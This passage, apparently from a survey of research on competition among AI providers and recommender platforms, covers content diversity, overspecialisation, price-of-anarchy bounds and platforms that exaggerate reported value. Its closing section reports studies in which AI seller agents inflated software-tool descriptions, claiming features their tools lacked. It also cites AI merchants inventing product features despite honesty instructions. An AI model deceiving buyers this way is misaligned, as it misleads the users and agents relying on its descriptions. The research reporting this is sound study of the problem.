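A provider can make a generator's less likely answers more common by changing the prompt or the randomness of the output. Raghavan assumes that the provider cannot change which answers are more likely than others, so if the generator produces "salmon" more often than "snapper" under one prompt, it never does the reverse under another. Without some limit of this kind, providers could get any output they liked from any generator, and sharing a generator would not make their content alike.

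Suppose two providers share a generator, and the two possible kinds of content are worth 3 and 2, with $\gamma=1$. If its rival produces the first kind with probability $p$, a provider earns on average $3(1-p/2)$ by producing the first kind and $1+p$ by producing the second. These payoffs are equal at $p=4/5$, so in equilibrium each provider produces the first kind 80% of the time. A provider with no competitor would always produce the first kind.

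Competition has added variety, but too little. If each kind counts once however many providers make it, the expected total value in equilibrium is 3.6. It would be 3.8 if both providers produced the first kind only 60% of the time, which is the best they can do with identical strategies. This happens because a provider who duplicates the first kind still earns 1.5, although the duplicate gives users nothing new. To guarantee the full value of 5, one provider would need a different generator that ranks the second kind first.

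Raghavan proves that this pattern is general when all providers use the same generator and strategy. More providers, or a higher $\gamma$, make the equilibrium more diverse or leave it unchanged, and the equilibrium is never more diverse than the social optimum. One distribution is more diverse than another if, for every $k$, its $k$ most likely kinds have a combined probability no larger than that of the other's $k$ most likely kinds. Wei and colleagues cite this work as evidence that competition often reduces diversity, which is the opposite of what it shows.

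With $\gamma=1$, providers come to produce each kind in proportion to its value as their number grows. In the example, their split approaches 60% and 40%, while the optimum approaches an even split. This difference barely reduces welfare when there are many providers, since at least one will almost certainly produce each kind. For any number of providers, equilibrium welfare is at least half of the best possible, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. When only unique content earns anything, the symmetric equilibrium matches the optimum, provided that welfare counts each kind once.

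### Language models playing Scattergories

Raghavan tested these predictions with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter. An answer scores only if no other player gives it. For a fish beginning with S, "snapper" may therefore be a better choice than "salmon".

The players used six small open language models to answer 25 letter-and-category pairs, and a seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. Each player could choose the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. This is separate from the temperature of the softmax allocation rule. In the main experiments, players who gave the same answer split the point, because the theory predicts no gap between equilibrium and optimum under the game's official rule.

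The equilibrium temperature rose as the number of players increased to 15, but never exceeded the best temperature for the group. The resulting welfare loss was small and well within the theoretical limit. For some models and numbers of players, no equilibrium existed in which everyone chose the same temperature.

Competition also changed which model was best. A lone player did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better. Raising the temperature made Llama 3.1's answers more varied, but much of the added variety came from wrong answers, whereas Phi-3.5 could produce more distinct correct answers. When players could choose between the two models, most chose Phi-3.5 once there were enough competitors. In every pair of models that Raghavan tested, both kept some users when there were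 enough players. This was true even of Llama 3.2 against Llama 3.1, although Llama 3.2 was weaker at every level of competition.

These are small models from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The scoring also treated "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which exaggerates variety somewhat. But the explanation for the reversal does not depend on these models. A benchmark that checks one answer at a time cannot measure how many different good answers a model can give.

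The assumption that prompts don't change a model's ranking was only roughly true. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three temperatures for each model, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. The rankings varied much less within a model than between models, and a standard clustering method could identify the model from the rankings alone. Longer prompts with personal details might produce more variation among users of the same model.

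A second experiment more closely resembles the game between providers. Each provider chose one of four image generators to make an app icon from a written description, and the user took the icon most similar to a hidden target. CogView4 came closest to the target on average, but other generators also attracted users. As the number of providers increased, up to 20, the images became more varied. They were still less varied than under the social optimum, but users got images almost as close to their targets.

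### When creators split into genres

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, creators choose a genre and can pay for higher quality, at a cost that grows as quality to the power $b$. This game has no pure equilibrium. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user with slightly higher quality, and a creator that is clearly ahead can save money by lowering quality a little. Creators therefore randomise, and Jagadeesan and colleagues study equilibria in which all creators use the same probabilities. They define specialisation as the case where these probabilities cover more than one genre.

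Whether generators specialise depends on how hard it is to please different users with the same content. Each piece of content of quality 1 has a list of its values to each user, with each value raised to the power $b$. A list's product is all its numbers multiplied together. If a weighted average of several lists has a higher product than any single list, every symmetric equilibrium has more than one genre. Otherwise, a single-genre equilibrium exists.

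Two users whose tastes have nothing in common have taste vectors at right angles. Content aimed at the first user gives the list (1, 0), and content aimed at the second gives (0, 1). Content halfway between is worth $1/\sqrt{2}$ to each user, and raising both values to the power $b$ and multiplying them gives $2^{-b}$. The average of the first two lists is (½, ½), with a product of ¼. Creators specialise when $b$ exceeds 2, because ¼ is then larger than $2^{-b}$.

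For two equally large groups whose tastes are at an angle $\varphi$, the threshold is

$$b^\star=\frac{2}{1-\cos\varphi}.$$

Creators specialise only if the exponent on the cost of quality is above a threshold, which is 2 when two user groups' tastes are at a right angle, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. When tastes are similar, creators therefore stay in one genre unless the cost of quality rises extremely steeply. That genre maximises the product of the users' values, so every group gets some value from it.

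The number of creators does not affect this threshold, whereas in Wei and colleagues' model, adding providers can break up a homogeneous equilibrium. The results differ because creators here can adjust their quality, while Wei and colleagues' providers pick from a fixed catalogue. In a single-genre equilibrium, each creator invests less in quality as rivals multiply, and the quality of its strongest rival has the same distribution however many creators there are. Leaving the shared genre therefore becomes no more attractive as the market grows.

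Above the threshold, under some smoothness conditions, creators spread over infinitely many blends of the two groups' tastes, because none knows what the others will make. Two distinct genres appear only in the limit of infinitely many creators. Even then, each genre leans towards one group's taste but matches it exactly only if the two taste vectors are at right angles.

Specialisation also weakens the pressure to improve quality. In a single-genre equilibrium, competition drives creators to spend all their expected revenue on quality, so they make no profit. With two creators and two users whose tastes are at right angles, there is an equilibrium for $b\ge 2$ in which each creator earns one unit of revenue on average and keeps $1-2/b$ as profit, which is half its revenue at $b=4$. Users get content closer to their tastes, but creators put less of their revenue into its quality. Jagadeesan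 and colleagues leave open whether users gain overall.

They also estimated the threshold from 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The threshold generally fell as they described tastes with more dimensions, so a platform that distinguishes more finely between users gives creators more reason to specialise. They did not estimate $b$ from the costs of actual films, so it is unclear which side of the threshold a real platform is on.

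### Providers that learn only from their own users

In practice, a provider learns what users want mostly from the people who already use it, whereas the models so far assume that it knows what every group wants. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows how learning this way can leave a provider unable to serve anyone else.

In Narang and colleagues' model, each user has a preferred provider, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty. With probability $\ell$, the user goes to that provider regardless of quality. Otherwise, the user goes to the provider whose model makes the smallest error for them. Narang and colleagues write $\ell$ as $\tau$, which is unrelated to temperature. After each visit, the chosen provider adjusts its model slightly to reduce its error on that user, and the other providers learn nothing.

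This creates a feedback loop in which a provider gets better at serving its current users, often at the expense of others. The others then have less reason to visit, so the provider gets no data that would help it improve for them. The process settles because the sum of the providers' errors on their own users, weighted by how many users each provider sees, is a potential function. But it may settle on models that are very poor for the population as a whole, which Narang and colleagues call the *overspecialisation trap*.

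The theorem applies when loyalty is at least one half. For any small error level and any larger one, there is a market where a single model could keep the average error across all users below the smaller level, yet learning always leads some provider to a model whose average error is above the larger level. When loyalty is lower, the market may have several possible outcomes, and the starting models affect which one it reaches.

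The proof uses two groups of users and two providers. Each user has a feature $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each provider predicts the user's answer as some multiple of $x$. Suppose the correct answer is $9x$ for 1% of users, who prefer provider 1, and $-x$ for the other 99%, who prefer provider 2. Provider 1 learns to predict $9x$, and provider 2 learns to predict $-x$. Across the population, provider 1 has an average squared error of 99, while a model that predicted $-0.9x$ would have an error of 0.99.

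Narang and colleagues looked for the same effect by simulating providers on three datasets. The providers predicted how 69,474 MovieLens users rated popular films, whether 38,221 people in Alabama census records had a job, and whether Amazon product reviews were positive. On all three datasets, some providers did much worse on the full population than a model trained on everyone's data, even when loyalty was only 0.3.

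The experiments use real data, but the researchers assigned the users' loyalties themselves. For the film and census data, they grouped people with similar features into five clusters and gave each cluster its own preferred provider. For the Amazon data, they did the same with nine product categories. Each provider therefore started with an unusually uniform group of loyal users, which makes specialisation more likely. The results show that the trap can arise with realistic data, but not how often it does.

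### Learning from rivals' models

Narang and colleagues propose that a provider should *probe* its rivals. The provider collects inputs that users across the market might send, submits them to other providers' models, and trains on the responses alongside data from its own users. If it probes several rivals, it uses the median response. A weight $p$ controls how much these responses count in training. Stanford's Alpaca language model was trained in a similar way, on text generated by an OpenAI model.

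Probing works only if the rivals' answers are accurate. They will be if most rivals have good models, or if the provider knows which rival leads the market. Even when every rival has overspecialised, a provider can learn to serve everyone if it knows which rival each kind of user prefers and asks that one. Narang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the provider's error across the whole population when it has enough accurate answers.

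In the simulations with loyalty of 0.7, one provider probed its rivals while the others learned as before. On the census data, the probing provider's accuracy rose from about 60% without probing to about 78% at $p=0.8$, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone's data. Around 50 answers from rivals were enough to produce most of the gain. On MovieLens, the provider's squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Probing also helped on the Amazon reviews, and it still helped on all three datasets when the provider sometimes asked the wrong rival.

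### Useful variety or a trap?

A provider's error across the whole population is a poor measure of how well users fare, because most of them may never use that provider. In the two-group example, every user goes to the provider that predicts their answer perfectly, so specialisation serves them better than any single model could. Suppose provider 1 now probes with $p=0.2$ and gets correct answers for a representative sample of users. Its overall error falls from 99 to about 1.2, but its own users are much worse off:

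| | Error for the 1% group | Error for the 99% group | Provider 1's error across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both providers specialise** | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| **Provider 1 probes with $p=0.2$** | 89 | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Both predict $-0.9x$** | 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first two columns give each group's error at the provider it uses. Even a small probing weight has a large effect because provider 1 trains on borrowed answers in every round, while its own users arrive in only one round in a hundred.

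The conflict is so sharp because the model's inputs don't reveal which group a user belongs to. If $x$ or some other feature did, a more flexible model could learn to serve new users without getting worse for its existing ones, and probing would have a clearer benefit. But if every provider copied the same market leader, their models would become more alike, and users might lose the variety that made specialisation useful.

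Specialisation harms users when they cannot get to the provider that suits them. Habit may keep them with a provider that serves them badly, or their needs may change after they have settled on one. A provider may also close. If provider 2 closed in the example, its users would move to provider 1 and face an average squared error of 100 until provider 1 learned from them. A broadly capable rival would protect them from this and make it harder for provider 2 to neglect quality or raise prices while it stayed open.

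One could tell whether specialisation helps or harms users by comparing the error they get from the provider they actually use with the error they would get from the best available provider and from a single model trained on everyone. In their main results on MovieLens, census and Amazon data, Narang and colleagues instead test each provider on the full population. These results show that some providers could not serve the whole market, but not how many users received worse predictions as a result.

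## How much do users lose compared with a cooperative design?

Competing providers sometimes choose the same generators that a planner would choose for the users' benefit. They do so in the two-generator example, where each provider offers a different generator and user welfare is 0.85. Adding a third generator to the catalogue changes this.

### A strong new generator that makes users worse off

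When there are two providers, both switch to the third generator, which is worth 0.91 to type A users and 0.77 to type B users. Type A users gain 0.01, but type B users lose 0.03 because nobody offers generator 2 any more, so user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. Wei and colleagues use this example to show that a larger choice of models can harm users.

A planner would replace generator 1 with the new generator and keep generator 2 for type B:

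| Generators offered | Provider payoffs | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 and 0.455 | 0.855 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.84 |

The price of anarchy is 0.855/0.84, or about 1.02. The new generator raises the best possible welfare but lowers the welfare users actually get.

Suppose the providers start with the planner's choice. If the one offering generator 2 switches to generator 3, it gains 0.02, its rival loses 0.035, and users lose the difference of 0.015. The provider that switches now serves half of type A and earns 0.91 for each of those users, who gain nothing because they already had generator 3. Economists call this *business stealing*, and it causes the loss because a provider earns the full value of every user it wins, even if a rival was serving that user just as well.

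Business stealing can also lead providers to choose different generators, but not the pair that maximizes welfare. In another example from Wei and colleagues, a planner would offer generators 1 and 2, for a welfare of 0.7526, but the providers settle on 2 and 3, for a welfare of 0.7389. If one provider offers generator 2, adding generator 1 raises welfare by 0.045, while adding generator 3 raises it by 0.031. But the second provider earns 0.38 from generator 3 and 0.25 from generator 1, because generator 3 takes more business from generator 2. The price of anarchy is again about 1.02.

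More competition can undo the loss. With three providers in the first example, one offers generator 2, so users get the full 0.855.

Wei and colleagues also give an example in which a third platform appears to lower average welfare from 0.2148 to 0.2097, but only because they swapped two figures. They list welfare as 0.2148 when the platforms offer generators 3 and 6, and as 0.1996 when they offer 1, 3 and 6. Adding generator 1 cannot hurt users who can still get 3 and 6, so these figures must be the other way round. With them corrected, the third platform raises average welfare from 0.1996 to 0.2097, and the example does not show that extra platforms can harm users.

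### Competition between trained image models

The same paper's image experiment tested generators that were not designed to illustrate a point. It used five fine-tuned models and six user groups, each making up 16–18% of the population. Two groups wanted only cats and dogs, while another wanted birds, deer, frogs and horses, which no single model covered well.

Besides enlarging the catalogue for three platforms, Wei and colleagues increased the number of platforms from one to six, with all five models available. User welfare rose as platforms were added but never reached the cooperative optimum. Platforms that chose early often took the best model and later had to share its users. Some that chose later earned more with a less popular model that no other platform offered.

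They also trained new models to win adoption by platforms. One method added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for outperforming existing models among valuable user groups. This model replaced the previous leader and raised welfare, although it produced a narrower range of images. The other method trained the model more often on pictures that valuable groups liked. That model only came close to the previous leader, and adding it to the catalogue lowered welfare. A new model can therefore help or harm users, depending on what platforms stop offering in response.

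Wei and colleagues repeated each game only three times. They say that equilibrium rarely reaches the optimum, but their examples include several cases where it does. The experiment is too small to show how common a loss is.

### Would joint ownership help?

If one company owned both providers, it would have no reason to make one take users from the other. With value-weighted payoffs and the hardmax rule, the payoffs add up to user welfare. In the three-generator example, the owner would therefore offer generators 2 and 3 and earn 0.855, instead of 0.84 from offering generator 3 twice. Under softmax, the payoffs still add up to the value users actually receive.

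The result changes if every user brings in the same payment and quality costs money. In the model of Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt with two creators and one type of user, total revenue is 1 and content of quality $q$ costs $q^2$. In equilibrium, each creator spends a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A creator that spends 0.6 wins 60% of the time, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in that range. The better of the two products has an average quality of 0.8.

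A joint owner would collect the same revenue of 1 at any quality, so it would cut quality to zero and keep all the revenue as profit. A planner with the same budget would spend it all on one product and give users a quality of 1. Competition wastes money on the losing product, but users still do far better than under joint ownership.

Users in this model cannot leave the market. If they could, a joint owner would keep quality just high enough to keep them from leaving. A cooperative design aims at user welfare by definition, but cooperating providers serve users only to the extent that the providers' revenue depends on what users get.

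### A guarantee of at least half

The losses in the worked examples are small, but other examples might be much worse. For the top-K rule, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and match how well each item suits each user. They also assume that the noise in users' choices follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with its size set by $\beta$. The platform pays creators in proportion to the utility that users get from their content, including the part the platform cannot predict.

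The price of anarchy is then always below

$$1+\frac{1}{c},\qquad c=\frac{(b+1)\log(b+K)}{(b+K)\,[\log(b+K)-\log K]},\qquad b=e^{1/\beta}-1.$$

Since $c$ is never less than 1, users always get more than half of the best possible welfare. The bound holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium. It improves as the list gets longer or users' choices become more random:

| Items shown ($K$) | Bound at $\beta=0.1$ | Bound at $\beta=0.5$ |
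|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.19 |

A user choosing between a perfect match and an item that scores zero picks the perfect match about 88% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and almost always at $\beta=0.1$. When choices are this predictable, the bound is close to $2-\beta\log K$ for lists of ordinary length. Yao and colleagues stress that the bound approaches 1 as lists grow, but at $\beta=0.1$ a list would need more than 20,000 items for the bound to fall to 1.1.

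Part of the improvement comes from the welfare measure, which counts a longer list as a benefit in itself. At $\beta=0.5$, even a list of five items that all score zero is worth 0.80 to the user. Competition among creators cannot remove this benefit, so their choices matter less to measured welfare. If the randomness in users' choices reflected mistakes instead of tastes, a longer list would not bring this benefit.

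### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares an equilibrium profile $s$ with the cooperative optimum $s^*$. It uses two facts about the top-K rule. Each creator earns at least $c$ times the amount by which its presence raises welfare, and a creator adds less to welfare when more content is already available. Let $s_{-i}$ be the equilibrium profile without creator $i$. Then

$$W(s)=\sum_i u_i(s)\ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ \ge\ c\sum_i\bigl[W(s_i^*,s_{-i})-W(s_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ c\,[W(s^*)-W(s)].$$

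The equality holds because creators' payoffs add up to welfare. The first inequality holds because no creator can gain by switching to its optimal content. The second uses the link between a creator's payoff and its contribution. The third uses the fact that contributions shrink as content accumulates, so the gains from adding each creator's optimal content separately total at least as much as the gain from adding all of it at once. Rearranging the first and last expressions gives the bound. Tim Roughgarden developed this kind of proof, known as a smoothness argument, for games in general.

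When each user gets one item, $c=1$. A creator then earns the full value of each user it wins but raises welfare only by how much its item improves on the next-best one, so it earns at least what it contributes. Business stealing therefore causes a welfare loss but also limits it, because a creator that could add a lot to welfare would earn a lot by doing so.

The same reasoning applies to the platforms Wei and colleagues study, under the hardmax rule with truthful scores, because their game is the case where $K=1$. In any equilibrium of that game, users get at least half of the cooperative optimum. The guarantee may not hold in best-response cycles, because providers in a cycle may have regret.

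Users can lose nearly half of what a cooperative design would give them. Suppose ten users want one topic, nine others each want a different topic, and ten creators can each cover a single topic. If all ten creators cover the popular topic, each wins one user on average. A creator who switched to another topic would also win one user, so none gains by switching. Only 10 of the 19 users get what they want, although the creators could have served all 19 by each covering a different topic. The price of anarchy is 1.9, and it approaches 2 in larger versions of the example.

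The exact worst case is less clear for longer lists. For low levels of randomness, Yao and colleagues construct games whose price of anarchy is fairly close to the bound. With $\beta=0.1$, lists of five and many creators, the worst case lies between about 1.55 and 1.84.

They also simulated markets in which half of the users belonged to one group and the rest to smaller groups. With five creators and $\beta=0.1$, the highest price of anarchy in ten random markets was 1.72 when users saw one item and 1.42 when they saw five. At $\beta=0.5$ with five items, it was only 1.02. In the simulations based on film ratings, 100 creators, even when choosing almost at random, brought average welfare to within about 3% of the best that Yao and colleagues could find. Their search was approximate, so the true optimum may be higher. Creators still made more dramas, the most popular genre, than the best mix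 would contain.

### Paying for exposure removes the limit

The guarantee fails if creators are paid for the number of users they win instead of the value they provide. Suppose one creator can make either a specialised item, worth 1 to the first of two users and nothing to the second, or a bland item, worth 0.01 to each. All other creators offer items worth nothing to either user. Each user sees only the highest-scoring item.

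The bland item wins both users. The specialised item wins the first user and ties for the second, so with many rivals it wins little more than one user. A creator paid for exposure therefore makes the bland item, and the users get 0.02 in total instead of 1. The price of anarchy is 50, and it grows without limit as the bland item's value approaches zero. Paying creators by value would solve the problem here, because the specialised item would earn 1 and the bland item 0.02.

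Yao and colleagues use this construction to prove that the price of anarchy under exposure payments can be arbitrarily large when users see one item or choose with almost no randomness. For longer lists with a little randomness, they prove only that it can exceed 2. In simulations where creators could make either content for one group or "safe" content that everyone liked somewhat, exposure payments led to lower welfare than value-based payments. The gap was widest when the safe content was worth little, and it narrowed as lists grew longer or choices became more random.

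They do not establish what happens when pay depends partly on value. In the example with the bland item, the creator switches to the specialised item once slightly more than half of its pay depends on value, but another example could require a larger share.

### Better predictors, fewer correct answers

When providers compete, better AI can also leave users worse off. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, study providers that predict an answer for each user and try to attract as many users as possible. Users choose a provider that gets their answer right, or choose at random if all are right or all are wrong.

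Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for the other 40%, and three providers know nothing else about the users. If all three predict "yes", each gets a third of the users, but one could get 40% by switching to "no". In equilibrium, two predict "yes" and one predicts "no", so every user can find a correct provider, whereas the best single predictor would be wrong for 40% of users.

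Now suppose the providers can tell two equally large groups apart. In the first group, 40% of the correct answers are "yes", and in the second, 80% are. A single predictor's lowest possible error rate, called the *Bayes risk*, falls from 40% to 30%. The providers still offer both answers to the first group. But in the second group, a provider that predicted "no" would win only 20% of the users, less than the third it gets by predicting "yes". All three therefore predict "yes", and 10% of the population cannot get a correct answer from any provider.

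More generally, suppose a share $\alpha$ of users with the same observable features need the less common of two answers. With $m$ providers, at least one offers that answer if $\alpha$ is above $1/m$, and none does if $\alpha$ is below $1/m$. Better information can push a minority below this threshold. With two equally well-known providers, the threshold is one half, so users' error rate always equals the Bayes risk, which better information cannot raise.

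The effect is limited in size. With $m$ providers, the share of users left without a correct answer is always less than $1/m$, whereas a planner could serve everyone by having one provider give each answer. The price of anarchy is therefore below $m/(m-1)$, which is 1.5 for three providers and about 1.11 for ten.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same reversal in experiments with 50,000 images, each representing a user. Each provider trained its own simple classifier on image features from the same pretrained network. In the two-category task, features from ResNet50 gave a lower Bayes risk than those from the older AlexNet. With three or four providers, users also did better with ResNet50, but with five or eight they did better with AlexNet. Both networks are old, and the providers did not set prices or collect data, so the experiments show that the effect is possible but not that it occurs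 with current AI products.

The paradox also depends on users being able to tell which provider is right. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that users learn this by trying several providers. If users in the worked example chose blindly among the same predictions, better information would cut the share of wrong answers from 47% to 33%. The paradox therefore matters most where users can easily check an answer but could not have produced it themselves.

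*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from a similar model of competition, in which users leave the market if they cannot find a correct provider. With two providers, each one's market share is half the sum of its accuracy and the share of users for whom it alone is correct. Suppose model 1 is correct for 80% of users, model 2 for 75%, and at least one of them for 90%. If one provider already offers model 1, the other gets 42.5% of users by offering model 2, but only 40% by copying model 1. It therefore gains users by choosing the less accurate model, and 90% of users can get a correct answer instead of 80%.

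This works if the number of users for whom only model 2 is correct is at least half the number for whom only model 1 is correct. If model 2 were correct for only 70% of users and added only 5 percentage points to the number served, both providers would offer model 1. They would serve 80% of users instead of the 85% they could serve by offering different models. The guarantee of half also applies to this market, because the providers' market shares add up to the number of users served.

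In experiments with synthetic and real data, Einav and Rosenfeld found that welfare was usually highest with only a few competing providers, after one round of updates. Providers that simply maximised accuracy could harm both themselves and users. They also prove, in a simple two-provider case, that when one provider moves away from the most accurate model to gain users, its rival gains too, because the two now share fewer users.

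The two papers are compatible. Einav and Rosenfeld emphasise what users gain from having more competitors, while Jagadeesan and colleagues keep the number of competitors fixed and improve the information they all share. In the example with three providers, which works in both models, better information still leaves 10% of users without a correct answer when unserved users can leave.

### When users abandon the alternative

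In all these models, a provider remains just as useful however many people use it. A discussion forum is different because it needs people to answer questions. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models competition between a forum such as Stack Overflow and an AI service that answers the same questions. The title refers to Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer.

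The AI company earns money from each user and decides when to pay for retraining. Its answers become less useful the longer it goes without retraining. The forum becomes less useful as people leave. In each round, users choose between the AI and the forum with a softmax rule, based on how useful each was in the previous round.

In the paper's example, the AI is worth 3 to a user just after training, and its value halves each round until the company retrains it. The forum is worth $1-p$ when a share $p$ of users choose the AI, so it would be worth 1 if everybody used it. Everyone starts with the AI. If the company never retrains it, average welfare falls from 3 in the first round to 0.34 by the fifth. Users' total welfare over the first six rounds is still higher than the forum alone would have given them, but from the seventh round on the total is lower. Users return to the forum only gradually,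 and because the softmax rule makes their choices partly random, about a third keep using the AI even when it is almost worthless.

With the costs in the example, the company would not choose this schedule, because it earns the most over 20 rounds by training the AI seven times. Users are then better off than with the forum alone. The paradox appears if users always choose whichever service was better in the previous round. An empty forum is worth nothing, so even a very outdated AI keeps every user, and the company has no reason to pay for retraining. Over 20 rounds, each user gets about 6 in total, compared with 20 from a forum that everyone used and 60 from an AI retrained every round.

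The price of anarchy is therefore about 10, and it doubles if the number of rounds doubles. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that it can be arbitrarily large. Everyone would gain by returning to the forum together, but a single user who returned would find it empty. In this version of the example, a rule requiring the company to retrain at least every five rounds would make users better off than without the AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat derive similar limits for regulators who do not know how many people use each service.

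The AI company is the only strategic player in this model. A rival could win all the users by keeping its own AI model up to date, so the unlimited loss depends partly on a lack of competition. Answers may also go out of date more slowly in services that search the web before responding.

The model also leaves out the forum's role as a source of training data, so retraining fully restores the AI's quality even if the forum is empty. If the AI needed new posts to learn from, an empty forum would limit how much retraining could help, but the company would also have a reason to keep the forum active. *Economics of Content Creation With Generative AI* (Taitler, 2026) summarises later work that includes this link. In that work, an AI that leaves some questions unanswered can increase both its own revenue and user welfare, because this leads people to create data that the AI can learn from.

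### What separates small losses from large ones

Users' losses depend more on how a provider's pay relates to its contribution than on the number of providers or whether their generators differ. Users are guaranteed at least half the welfare of a cooperative design when each provider earns at least what it adds to welfare and providers together earn no more than users receive. Under exposure payments, a creator can add 1 to welfare with a specialised item but earn about twice as much from a bland item that adds only 0.02. An outdated AI with no rival earns money from every user while leaving them worse off than if it did not exist.

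Exposure payments do less harm when the options that win users are worth nearly as much to them as the best alternative. In the prediction markets, a provider attracts users from its rivals only by giving them a correct answer, which limits the loss to users who get a wrong answer from every provider. But a creator can win users with a bland item worth almost nothing to them, so the loss there has no limit.

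A service that charges a flat subscription resembles the exposure model as long as its users stay. A service that charges per use is closer to the value-weighted model if people use it more when it helps them more. Neither is an exact match, since people may keep a subscription out of habit or use a service heavily because its first answer was wrong.

The guarantee also requires scores to match what content is worth to users. If a provider can win users with content whose score overstates its value, a payment based on that score can reward the provider for making users worse off.

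## What happens when a provider can raise its score without improving its content?

Scores are often estimates of value based on clicks, viewing time or what providers write about themselves. A catchier headline or a bolder description can raise such a score and is usually easier to produce than better content. Developers can also train a language model directly on audience approval.

### An equilibrium in which every platform exaggerates

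Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a market in which a user's agent asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. The item that a platform recommends has a true value $r$ between 0 and 1. The platform cannot change the item, but it chooses how much to exaggerate, $\lambda$, and reports the value

$$A=r+\lambda(1-r),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

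The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much a platform exaggerates the value of its content. A truthful platform has $\lambda=0$, and a platform with $\lambda=1$ reports the highest possible value whatever it offers. At $\lambda=0.5$, an item worth 0.3 is reported as worth 0.65. The model has no penalty for exaggerating.

The user's agent applies the softmax rule to the reported values, with a temperature that Zheng and colleagues write as $\nu$. The user then learns the true value of the item they consumed, but nothing about the others. Payoffs are value-weighted.

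Suppose there are two platforms, a strong one with an item worth 0.9 and a weak one with an item worth 0.3. At $\nu=0.2$, the outcomes are:

| | Strong platform's payoff | Weak platform's payoff | Users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both truthful** | 0.857 | 0.014 | 0.87 |
| **Only the weak platform exaggerates fully** | 0.340 | 0.187 | 0.53 |
| **Only the strong platform exaggerates fully** | 0.874 | 0.009 | 0.88 |
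| **Both exaggerate fully** | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.60 |

Each platform earns more by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate fully, both report a value of 1, so the agent can't use the reports to choose between them and picks each half of the time. Users get 0.6 on average, the same as they would by choosing at random.

It is an equilibrium for every platform to report 1, however many platforms there are. If a platform's $n-1$ rivals all report 1, it does best by reporting 1 too, which gets it $1/n$ of the users. Any lower report would get it fewer. Zheng and colleagues do not show that platforms would always learn to behave this way.

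Value-weighted payoffs don't prevent the problem, because a platform with a poor item still earns something from every user it misleads. Users are no longer guaranteed at least half of the best possible welfare. If one of ten platforms has an item worth 1 and the others have items worth nothing, users get 0.1 on average, but they would get 1 if a planner sent them all to the best item. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, and in larger markets of this kind it equals the number of platforms.

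### Do AI sellers exaggerate as much as they can?

Economists call claims *cheap talk* when they are free to make and buyers cannot check them. When every seller wants to be chosen regardless of quality, in theory sellers will make whatever claims attract buyers, until the claims carry no information. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents selling real software tools.

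The experiment used 20 tools from an online store, ten that collect Amazon data and ten that collect Instagram data. Before the market opened, every tool was tested on 360 questions, such as what a particular product costs, to find out which ones it could answer. An AI seller agent for each tool then rewrote the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The agent saw an example of its tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. AI buyer agents then chose a tool for each question based only on the descriptions.

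The result depended on which model ran the sellers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the market came close to the equilibrium in which everyone exaggerates. About half of the data fields that a description claimed to provide were missing from the output its seller had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, so the descriptions became more alike even though the tools did not. Buyers chose the first tool in a shuffled list for 61–79% of questions. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on the Amazon questions, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on the Instagram questions.

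One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions. No buyer chose it until its seller began describing it as a tool for collecting product data. Buyers then chose it as many as 53 times per round. The seller twice returned to a more accurate description, and both times buyers stopped choosing the tool until the seller copied the product tools' descriptions again.

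With the other four models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), sellers exaggerated much less. They also claimed some fields that their tools usually failed to return, but few of their claims contradicted the output they had seen. Buyers' success never fell by more than seven points. It rose in 11 of the 16 markets because descriptions that listed more of a tool's real features made it easier to choose between useful tools. Competition over descriptions can therefore help users when the descriptions are mostly accurate.

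Even so, the best tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and website. With restrained sellers, the customers it lost chose other useful tools, so buyers were only slightly worse off.

The restraint shows that AI sellers do not always exaggerate when it would benefit them, but it is a weak safeguard. Tang and colleagues used the same model for all ten sellers in a market, so they did not test whether a restrained seller would keep its customers against a rival that exaggerated. Restraint also depends on the seller's instructions, which the company behind the tool writes. When Tang and colleagues told the Gemini sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, buyers' success rate was 30%, compared with 41% over the same rounds without that message. One sentence asking the sellers to describe only what their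 tool returned raised it to 94%. Such requests do not always work, though. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants invented product features when told to beat a rival, despite an instruction to be honest.

### Learning from past exaggeration

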